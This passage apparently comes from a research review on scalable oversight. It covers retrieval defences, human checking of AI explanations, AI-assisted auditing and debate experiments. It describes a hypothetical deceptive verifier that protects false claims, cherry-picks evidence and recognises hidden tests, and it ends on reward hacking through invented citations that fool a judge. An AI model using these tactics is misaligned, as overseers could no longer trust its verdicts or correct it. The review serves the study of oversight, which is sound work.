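### How well do the defences work?

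The most direct defence against selective citation is for the judge to run its own search. In the drug example, it might find some of the seven missing trials. None of the experiments above measured how much this helps. *GPE* can let verifiers search for themselves, but all its reported tests used supplied documents. An independent search also protects less against an outsider, who may have planted pages for the judge to find.

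Another defence is to check where documents come from. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies each document's search score by a weight for the reliability of its source, and *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) surveys several related methods. These methods should make it harder for a page from an unknown site to reach the judge, but they don't stop a model from quoting reputable sources selectively, as GopherCite sometimes did.

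A claim's source already has some influence on models, but repetition can override it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people and places, each attributed to an invented source. Most models preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. But when one social media account's version appeared twice, every model preferred it to the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Two copies from different accounts shifted preferences by 34 points. Naming both accounts above a single copy shifted them by only 6, and the models still preferred the government source.

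This is the best evidence here for limiting the influence of any one origin. A system could show each repeated text only once. That was easy in the experiment because the copies were identical, but Schuster and colleagues note that removing duplicates is harder in real collections. Telling models to ignore repetition helped, though usually not enough. Additional training combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% in a 4-billion-parameter model. These models were answering questions, not judging another model's answers.

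Other defences look for documents that don't fit with the rest. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a model answers the question from each document separately. Another model checks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers are consistent, favouring higher-ranked search results if there is a tie. Shen and colleagues report that this withstands attacks better than earlier defences. They also prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are planted and the contradiction checker is accurate enough, the chance of keeping any planted document falls rapidly as the number of documents grows.

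The method relies on honest documents outnumbering planted ones. If two of three documents are planted and agree with each other, the method will tend to keep them and discard the honest one. It also can't detect a one-sided selection of true documents. The three favourable drug trials are consistent with one another, so it would keep them all.

*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested a filter that combines similarity of meaning with similarity of wording. It caught 70% to 86% of planted passages. An older filter, which had reportedly caught 94% of cruder ones, caught only 27% to 38%. On one of two datasets, the new filter recovered 73% to 80% of the performance the verifier had lost. But the passages were planted only in the evidence used to train the verifier, and the test evidence was clean, so the result shows that a filter can protect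 a judge's training, but not how well it would protect a trained judge from planted search results.

Finally, the judge can seek evidence against the answer. RAFTS does something similar by arguing both sides. It was more accurate than the direct method for both models when all three documents were planted, but much less accurate for GPT-5.4 when only one was. RAFTS builds both arguments from the same documents, so it can't supply a fact that they leave out. An opposing debater with access to other evidence might. The judge would still have to weigh the two sides properly, which the judges Xu tested often failed to do.

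Giving each side equal space can also mislead. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of the observations have a value of 9 and the rest 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the judge to reach a high number and shows only 9s, while the other wants a low number and shows only 4s. If each gets half the space, the judge sees an average of 6.5.

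Cao and Sun's solution is to assign every observation a slot before anyone knows its value, and to leave the slot empty if its owner withholds the result. If both advocates have many observations, the one who wants a high number fills about a fifth of their slots and the other fills about four-fifths. The judge then sees the right mix of 9s and 4s, and the average is 5. Nobody has tested this mathematical result on model judges, and the method requires a list of the evidence before the results are in. Clinical trial registers provide such lists for some medical questions. In the drug example, the judge would have learned from a register that seven trials were missing.

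## Do human overseers judge better with sources in front of them?

Most of the judges so far have been language models. People can also check an answer against its sources, but they read slowly. They can save time by reading another model's explanation of the retrieved passages instead, but the explanation can pass on that model's mistakes.

### Passages or an explanation?

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) paid 80 people to decide whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, so the participants weren't overseeing a model. Each participant saw 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. Some saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by an automatic search. Some saw explanations from the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which had read the same paragraphs and was right about 78% of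 the claims.

| What participants saw | Accuracy, all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% |

The two approximate figures combine the last two columns in proportion to ChatGPT's accuracy.

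Participants took 1.0 minute per claim with the explanation, 2.5 with the passages and 2.7 with both. Overall, they were as accurate with the explanation as with the passages, but slightly less accurate than if they had accepted every ChatGPT verdict. An overseer is useful mainly when the model is wrong, and in those cases the explanation lowered accuracy from 49% to 35%, which is worse than guessing.

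Adding the passages didn't clearly reverse the loss of accuracy. Accuracy on these claims was 43% with both and 54% with the passages alone. The difference was not statistically significant, since each condition had only 16 participants, who saw four or five such claims each.

The passages alone didn't help much on these claims either. The claims may have been harder, but ChatGPT and the participants also relied on the same search, which missed at least one necessary sentence for 18.5% of the claims. ChatGPT's accuracy was 68% on those claims and 80% on the rest, and people's accuracy fell too. A person who reads the same passages as the model is not a fully independent check on it. Participants with passages were also more confident than those with explanations, even when they were wrong.

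People who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then listed facts that supported the claim. Stronger models contradict themselves less, so overseers can't rely on contradictions to spot their errors.

Asking ChatGPT to argue both sides reduced the harm from wrong explanations, but it also made correct ones less useful, because participants had to choose between two plausible arguments. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers, ChatGPT's supporting argument simply asserted that he did, although the passages listed him as fifth.

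In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the full document, retrieved passages or a model's explanation. The passages and the explanation each saved time without lowering overall accuracy. But when an answer combined material into a list or summary, people were somewhat less accurate with either one than with the full document. They also relied more on the AI's answer in these cases when they had the explanation.

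### Explanations that point to their evidence

An explanation might be safer if readers can easily compare it with its source. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty. The team chose the claims so that half the verdicts were wrong.

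Every participant could open two evidence documents next to the AI's verdict. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Both explanations quoted the documents. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

| Explanation | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
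| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The explanations had no significant effect on reliance. Counting "do more research" as flagging a prediction, balanced accuracy was 0.68 to 0.70 in all three groups.

The two experiments made different comparisons, so this result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only passages never learned ChatGPT's verdict, while those who saw an explanation did, so some of the harm could have come from the verdict itself. Warren and colleagues gave everyone both a verdict and access to the evidence, so only the explanation differed. Their participants could also decline to use a prediction without having to say it was wrong.

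The explanations also differed. They quoted specific parts of two documents, which made mismatches easier to spot, and the researchers had lightly edited them. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

Still, participants used more than a third of the wrong predictions even though the evidence was one click away. Participants also read less when they had an explanation. Of those without one, 83% opened every evidence document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Even the lower rates are high compared with earlier studies, in which people followed links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time.

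Warren and colleagues warn that explanations of this kind could be highly persuasive if a model cherry-picked its evidence or quoted it out of context. Their participants seemed fairly alert to this, but they had only two documents to read, and these problems would be harder to spot in longer or more complex ones. In the drug example, an explanation that accurately quoted the three favourable trials would match its evidence perfectly. Some participants also trusted passages more if they contained statistics, although the team had hidden where the passages came from.

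Presentation can have a large effect on what people notice. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) had 90 people rate ten statements, four of them wrong, about data from a shopping website. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), the wrong statements averaged 1.63 with no explanation, 0.03 with the code behind the figures and −2.17 with a citation that displayed each step of the calculation. But the citation also marked every error in red, so participants may have been responding to a warning that was always right. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would have found the errors from the calculation alone.

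### Evidence for the cases a model finds hard

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind report an experiment closer to real oversight, which used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. An AI rater that searched the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People who did their own research online judged 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% by majority vote.

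People were more accurate than the AI rater on the sentences where it was least confident, even though those figures suggest they have little to add. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Letting people decide these 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

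The team then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing people the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence led them to follow its mistakes. Showing only its search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With this help, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. If people were given the same 280 sentences, they must have judged about 85% of them correctly.

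The AI was therefore better at finding useful evidence for these sentences than at deciding what the evidence meant. An overseer could use a model's searches without seeing its conclusions, though the model would still choose what the overseer reads. As the raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading forms of assistance became harmful.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem with showing people a model's conclusions. On 122 items where the model had low confidence, seeing its two most likely answers made people more accurate when the model was right but didn't meaningfully help when it was wrong. The same imbalance didn't appear when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

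### When searching makes false stories more believable

People who search for themselves don't depend on a model's selection of sources. But Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, found that searching made people more likely to believe false news stories in all five of their experiments. The participants judged published articles, which six professional fact-checkers also rated, rather than a model's output.

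The table shows how searching changed the share of stories that participants called true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | False stories | True stories |
|---|---|---|
| New stories, separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| New stories, same people before and after searching | +7.1 | +2.1 |
| The same stories three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| Popular stories about COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 |
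| New stories, with searches recorded | +10.7 | +15 |

All the increases for false stories were statistically significant, while those for true stories in the second and fourth experiments were not. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly called a story false changed their verdict to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called one true changed their verdict to false.

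Searching mostly made people more willing to believe the stories they checked, whether true or false. Balanced accuracy changed by no more than 2.5 points in either direction, if a false story counts as caught whenever the participant didn't call it true. Searching still increased belief after fact-checkers had had months to publish corrections.

The quality of the search results seems to matter. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google returned. Searching raised belief in false stories among people who got at least a tenth of their links from sites rated unreliable, but made no difference among people who saw only very reliable sites. The researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

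The search terms people used help explain who got poor results. About 9% of queries repeated the article's headline or web address. For false stories, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false headline warned of an "engineered famine" in the United States. Among queries that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, but none of those that used only "famine" did. The distinctive phrase led searchers to other sites telling the same story.

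Someone checking a model's answer could make the same mistake by pasting its wording into a search engine. The judge in TALE avoids this on its first search by writing the query from the question alone.

### Specialists who audit an AI's case

Most people in these experiments were not experts in what they were checking, but *DeepFact* recruited PhD students who had published research in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student proposed six research questions from their own specialty, and three AI systems (one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open system) wrote long reports on them. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each system.

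They judged 40 claims per report, selected to favour claims that were important or likely to be wrong. The team also mixed in hidden test claims with known answers, which made up a quarter of the items. To create false ones, it altered sentences from the reports to imitate three kinds of error that AI systems make:

- **Collecting sources.** One altered sentence swapped two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
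- **Analysing them.** Another changed the frequency of a gene that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics from about one in 1,000 cells to one in 300.
- **Generalising from them.** A third turned one of several factors behind language learners' listening scores into the main one.

The true test claims were narrow statements with explicit citations, and both a language model and a person had checked them against the source. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

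On their own, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Of the 143 claims, 120 were false, so someone who flagged everything would have scored 84%. The specialists must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims. They weren't careless, but checking a single claim in such a report can take hours.

The team then used a procedure called Audit-then-Score. The benchmark starts with the specialist's verdict on each claim and the reasons for it. An AI verifier checks the claim independently. If it disagrees, it submits its own verdict with evidence, and the specialist decides which case is stronger. The team puts accepted changes into a new version of the benchmark and scores the verifier against it. The specialists didn't know how good each verifier was, and the team told them that both the verifier and their own earlier verdicts could be wrong.

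| Round | Verifier | Test claims judged correctly | Share of specialists' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 5.7% |

SmolAgents is a general-purpose agent that can search the web. DeepFact-Eval is the team's own verifier. It reads the whole report for context on the claim, then writes several search queries. A smaller model summarises the documents Google returns, and DeepFact-Eval generates follow-up questions about each one to recover details the summary left out. If there still isn't enough evidence, DeepFact-Eval can search once more before giving a verdict and its reasons.

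With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval matched the benchmark's final verdicts on 83.4% of claims, at $1.16 per claim. SAFE, using the same model, matched them on 55.9%. SAFE works from short search extracts, but evidence for a claim in a research report is often spread across a document. The comparison may overstate DeepFact-Eval's advantage, though, because the specialists had accepted some of its arguments when setting those verdicts.

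### What the rise from 61% to 91% shows

The first audit gives the clearest view of what the specialists contributed. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of test claims:

| Before the audit | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the verifier right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the specialist right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

Before the audit, the specialists were right on 87 claims and the verifier on 104. Afterward, the specialists were right on 115, more than if they had simply adopted the verifier's verdicts. They ended up right in 51 (81%) of the 63 cases where they had disagreed with the verifier, accepting 80% of its correct challenges and rejecting 83% of its wrong ones.

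This supports the idea that auditing a case is easier than building one. A specialist checking a claim from scratch has to find the relevant papers and notice what is wrong, while an auditor can start from a specific objection, such as a swapped citation, and look at the evidence for it.

But the experiment had no group that reviewed its verdicts without a verifier's help. Specialists can use a disagreement to decide where to look again, and some of the gain may have come from that second look. The later rounds are harder to interpret because the verifiers improved while the specialists became more familiar with the same claims. The final 90.9% therefore can't be credited to auditing alone, and much of the last improvement may have come from GPT-5.

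The team also had the three AI verifiers audit one another. In every pairing, the auditor's final verdicts were more accurate than those of the verifier it audited. Pairs did about equally well whether the weaker or the stronger verifier was the auditor, which is encouraging for weaker overseers. The team concludes that the available evidence limits an audit more than the auditor's skill does. But all three verifiers could search the web and analyse papers, so this doesn't show that someone with little knowledge of the subject could do the same.

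An audit also doesn't correct shared mistakes, because it relies on disagreements between the specialists and the verifier. The specialists had no challenge to consider on the 16 claims that they and the verifier had both got wrong, and they corrected none of them.

### If the verifier were deceptive

The experiment included mistaken verifiers, but none that tried to mislead the specialists. A deceptive verifier could choose which claims to challenge. To protect a false claim that a specialist had accepted, it could agree with the specialist, and no audit would follow. It could also challenge a correct verdict by citing only real papers that supported the other side. The specialist would then have to find the omitted evidence, the kind of work auditing was supposed to save.

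Suppose a verifier agreed with all 56 of the specialists' initial mistakes and challenged all 87 of their correct verdicts. In the first audit, wrong challenges changed a correct verdict in 4 of 23 cases. At that rate, the specialists would lose about 15 correct verdicts and their accuracy would fall from 61% to about 50%. That rate comes from honest errors, and a verifier that chose its evidence to persuade might succeed more often.

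Hidden test claims would probably expose a verifier that behaved this way on every claim, but they would be less useful against one that could recognise the tests, or that deliberately gave false verdicts only on a few claims that affected its goals. Test claims cover only the kinds of error that their makers thought to insert. A second verifier with its own access to evidence could challenge claims that the first had let pass, as long as the two didn't make the same mistakes or work together.

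## Can debate bring the evidence to a judge that lacks it?

A lone verifier can protect a false claim by not challenging it. *Debate* adds a second model whose job is to win the opposite verdict. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less capable judge decides which is right. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain that debate should reward honesty if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

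Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert. The experimenters assign the expert an answer to defend, which is wrong half the time. The judge knows this but doesn't know whether the expert's answer is right. Consultancy represents a bad case of ordinary training on human ratings, where one persuasive model faces a judge who can't check its claims.

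Debate can also work as a kind of retrieval, in which two opposing debaters choose the evidence the judge sees. A model that picks its own citations can leave out whatever hurts its case, but an opponent that knows the same material can add it. In the drug example, the opponent could cite the seven trials that found no benefit.

### A story that only the debaters can read

Most experiments on this question use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers mainly choose its science fiction stories, which are about 28,000 characters long, because people are unlikely to know the answers already. The judge sees a question with two possible answers, the right one and a tempting wrong one. The debaters can read the whole story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote. Software compares each quotation with the story and marks exact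 matches as verified.

Verified quotations can still mislead. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about the main concern of an alien ship carrying human captives. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The arguments for both answers quote the same line, in which the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the humans arrive damaged. The argument for the wrong answer adds that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed.

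No quotation can show that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge who can't read the story needs one debater to point this out, and can then see whether the other quotes a line that does mention them.

Michael and colleagues limited each debater to 750 characters per turn, including at most 250 characters of quotations. After each round, the judge estimated how likely each answer was to be correct and chose whether to continue. Each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score, because an endless debate would eventually reveal the whole story and leave no knowledge gap between debaters and judge to study.

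### How much of the gap debate closes

The earliest results were discouraging. Parrish and colleagues hired writers to argue for each of two answers to questions about a story, and then to rebut each other's arguments. Human judges could look through the story for up to five minutes per judgment, and they always saw the extracts the writers had picked. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without the arguments, 72.8% with one argument for each answer and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. None of the differences was statistically significant. An earlier experiment with a single round of arguments had also found no benefit. But these judges had some time with the story, so the experiments don't show whether debate can help judges who have no access to the text.

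Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges. Their 19 participants, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, the figures were 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repetition.

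In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. Some judges were people, and others were language models about as capable as the debaters but couldn't see the story.

Khan and colleagues measure success by the share of the access gap that a method closes:

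gap closed = (accuracy with the method − accuracy without the text) / (accuracy with the text − accuracy without the text)

The model judges scored 48% without the story, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% with the story. Debate therefore closed about 62% of the gap between scores without and with the story. Judges scored 54% after consultancy, which closed about 13% of the gap.

| Experts and judges | Without the story | Consultancy | Debate | With the story | Gap closed by debate |
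|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) | 80% |
| GPT-4 experts, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) | 66% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, model judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 75.6% | 92.5% | 62% |
| GPT-4-Turbo experts, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% | 70–97% |

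The figures for human judges are less certain than they look. Michael and colleagues didn't test judges who had neither the story nor any arguments, but the judges' opening estimates were nearly always close to 50:50. The study's 92.5% ceiling comes from the debaters' ratings of how many official answers were correct. Khan and colleagues' 89% ceiling is the accuracy of the people who originally checked QuALITY's hard questions. Their study used only questions that all of those people had answered correctly, so the true ceiling is probably higher. If it were 100%, debate would have closed 70% of the gap instead of 97%.

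Even so, debate closed most of the gap while revealing very little of the text. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge saw 3.5% of the story on average. Human consultancies revealed 5.8% and led to less accurate verdicts.

None of these model judges was clearly less capable than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weaker judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges included three weaker models (Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B) as well as Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The tests covered QuALITY and two other tasks with a text hidden from the judge.

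On these tasks, every judge did best when it could read the text. Debate beat both consultancy and answering without the text, except for Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, which did no better with a debate than without the text. Even a weak judge should therefore read the source if it can. Debate is more useful when the source is too long to read, provided the judge can follow the arguments.

### Evidence or argument?

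A debate gives the judge passages from both sides and each side's criticism of the other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) separated the effects of the passages and the criticism on 433 QuALITY questions by adding two kinds of consultancy that fall between standard consultancy and debate.

| What the judge sees | Accuracy |
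|---|---|
| One consultant's case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can respond to the other | 77% |

Judges scored nine points higher with debate than with consultancy. Seven of those points came from seeing a case for each answer, even when the cases came from two consultants who did not know what the other had said. Rebuttal can explain at most the other two points, and those may instead come from training, since the debaters had trained against an opponent and the consultants had not. Judges were as accurate after one-round debates, in which the debaters could not respond to each other, as after two-round debates.

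The debaters were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the judge was a specially trained GPT-4-Turbo. The judge was therefore the stronger model, although it couldn't read the story. Small debaters may be poor at rebuttal, and a strong judge may not need it, so rebuttal might help more when better debaters face a weaker judge.

Khan and colleagues also found that the evidence mattered more than the argument. With GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, judgments were most accurate when debaters could only quote and least accurate when they could only argue. Adding arguments to the quotations made verdicts worse because it let the debater with the wrong answer explain the evidence away. People seem to favor the evidence too. In a survey of the study's human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Parrish and colleagues had earlier found that extracts from the story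 helped people, even though arguments didn't.

The judges' mistakes suggest that the second side helps because a dishonest consultant can withhold key evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get that evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74% in their experiment. Their judges asked for contrary passages, but when a consultant produced none, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding them or there were none.

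Debate makes it the opponent's job to find those passages, so its success depends on how well the honest debater chooses them. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates that the judge got wrong. In 26% of them, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A short extract can't easily show, for example, how a character changes over a whole story.

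Debate's lead over consultancy also depends on making the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas an ordinary assistant usually gives the answer it thinks is right. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, it chose the right one for 88% of the questions about a text the judge couldn't see. Judges were then more accurate with the consultant than with a debate in which one debater also chose its answer and the other had to argue against it.

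However, the judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In the debates, they were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but also somewhat more likely to reject a right one. An overseer who mainly wants to catch the model's mistakes might accept the extra rejections, but one who wants the highest overall accuracy would do better to trust a model that is right 88% of the time.

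### When no text is hidden

Hiding the story from the judge is an artificial handicap. Real overseers may instead lack knowledge or reasoning skill, and giving them a quotation won't necessarily help if they lack reasoning skill.

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on questions about mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge and debaters had the same material. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and Gemma 7B did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse when it judged debates between copies of itself.

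The transcripts suggest that some judges couldn't use what the debaters told them. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on a logic task in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge didn't act on it.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, found the same weakness on expert-level questions from GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and a third benchmark. They used cases where two models gave different answers and at least one was right. Weaker judges who saw a standard debate were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as if they had picked one of the two answers at random.

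Jiang and colleagues then told the models to work together. In each round, the models looked for the exact point of disagreement, and either could switch to the other's answer. The judge's accuracy rose to 62.1%. This setup leaves much of the decision to the models, because a judge will normally accept an answer that both support. That helps if the models are honest and can judge well when they might be wrong. If they agree on a wrong answer, or one deliberately misleads the other, the judge has no opposing case to consider. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally reliable.

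*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported a more encouraging result for people. Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. For instance, someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to believe that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research rather than limits on an existing market.

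| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain from debate was statistically significant for human judges, but about half of it only brought misinformed judges up to the 50% that guessing would give. Consultancy changed a separate group's accuracy from 51.3% to 48.8%, but that group began ten points higher than the debate group, so it had fewer wrong beliefs to correct.

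Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with debate, but the drop could be due to chance. In most of the settings Carro and colleagues tried, including some with small open models, debate produced no gain comparable to the one for people.

### Does debate mainly supply missing facts?

One explanation for these results is that debate helps when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. This explanation fits the QuALITY experiments, where the judge lacked the story and quotations helped more than arguments. Parrish and colleagues' judges, who could look through the story themselves, did no better with the arguments than without them.

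The explanation also fits Carro and colleagues' human judges. They lacked facts that Claude knew, even though nobody had hidden a document from them, and a single sentence about supersonic airliners could correct a false belief. The model judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, already knew about 85% of the answers, so the debaters had less to tell them. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Ethan Elasky and colleagues, which found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

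A debate, like a search, can give a judge a missing fact, but it helps little when the judge can't follow the reasoning. This would explain the poor results on logic and expert-level science.

But to benefit from debate, a judge seems to need both a gap in its knowledge and enough skill to tell which side has filled it correctly. Small open models presumably lacked many of the facts in Carro and colleagues' debates, yet most got no clear benefit. Gemma 7B lacked a whole article in Kenton and colleagues' tests and still gained nothing from hearing about it.

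The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment also had no verified quotations. If a debater defending a false statement invented supporting facts, the judge would have only the opponent's word against them. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to rely on evidence that the judge can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources.

### Debaters with search results

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) combined debate with web search. They used 121 claims about COVID-19, one of which was that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. For each claim, they collected Google results in advance and had GPT-4o expand their short extracts into fuller text. GPT-4o then argued both sides, citing factual sources for the true side and misinformation for the false one. The judges could question the debaters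 but couldn't open the sources.

The judges were people recruited online, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

Citations made a lone consultant quite capable of misleading judges. In 140 sessions, the consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, and the judge switched in about half of them. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched 75% of the time. Judges could therefore tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not well enough to make relying on a single consultant safe.

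The comparison with debate isn't entirely fair. All 68 participants did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then invited the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge debates. The debate judges were therefore more practised and possibly better at judging. But before the debates they were only about two points more accurate than the full group had been before the consultancies, so selection and practice probably don't explain the whole difference.

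Rahman and colleagues also tested a judge much smaller than the debaters. Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after debates, 19 points better than after consultancies and about the same as GPT-4o's 69.8%. Every debate in the experiment included sources, so it doesn't show how much the search results helped either people or models.

A verified quotation proves less when debaters can search the web. In QuALITY, any passage that appears in the story counts as true. On the web, software can confirm that a page contains certain words, but not that the page is right, so both sides can quote accurately from sources that contradict each other. About two-thirds of Rahman and colleagues' debates relied on conflicting evidence. Judges who couldn't see the sources had to decide which ones to believe from the debaters' descriptions.

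Search also makes it harder for a debater to supply evidence that the opponent leaves out. Both QuALITY debaters could read the entire story, but a debater on the web has to find the missing page first. If both debaters use a search engine that misses it, neither can show it to the judge. Khan and colleagues leave open whether their results would hold for much larger bodies of evidence, such as the published literature on a scientific question.

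Rahman and colleagues found factual sources easily but often had to search unreliable sites on purpose to find support for the false claims. With an ordinary search, the debater on the false side might have had less to cite, so the experiment may have removed an advantage that the truth has on the open web. That advantage would shrink on obscure subjects, or where someone had planted pages supporting the false claim.

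Unlike the judges in these experiments, a judge with its own search tool could open the cited pages and look for others. A debate might also help it search better. A non-specialist judge looking up whether a drug works may not know which of many pages matter, but once one debater says that the other's case leaves out seven trials, the judge can look for them.

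## What happens when a model is trained on the judge's verdicts?

Most of the judges discussed so far graded answers that already existed. In reinforcement learning, the usual training method, the judge's verdicts change the answers by making high-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts some kind of answer, the model learns to write more of that kind. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises while the real quality falls. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test can't rule this out, because the test contains only answers written before the training.

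### How a judge with 99% accuracy can fail

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, of which it always gets 600 right and can't get the other 400 right. On those 400 it usually gives a plain wrong answer, which the judge rejects. But one time in 40 it adds an invented citation, which always convinces the judge. On a test with one answer per question, the judge accepts all 600 right answers and about 10 of the 400 wrong ones, so its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both about 99%.

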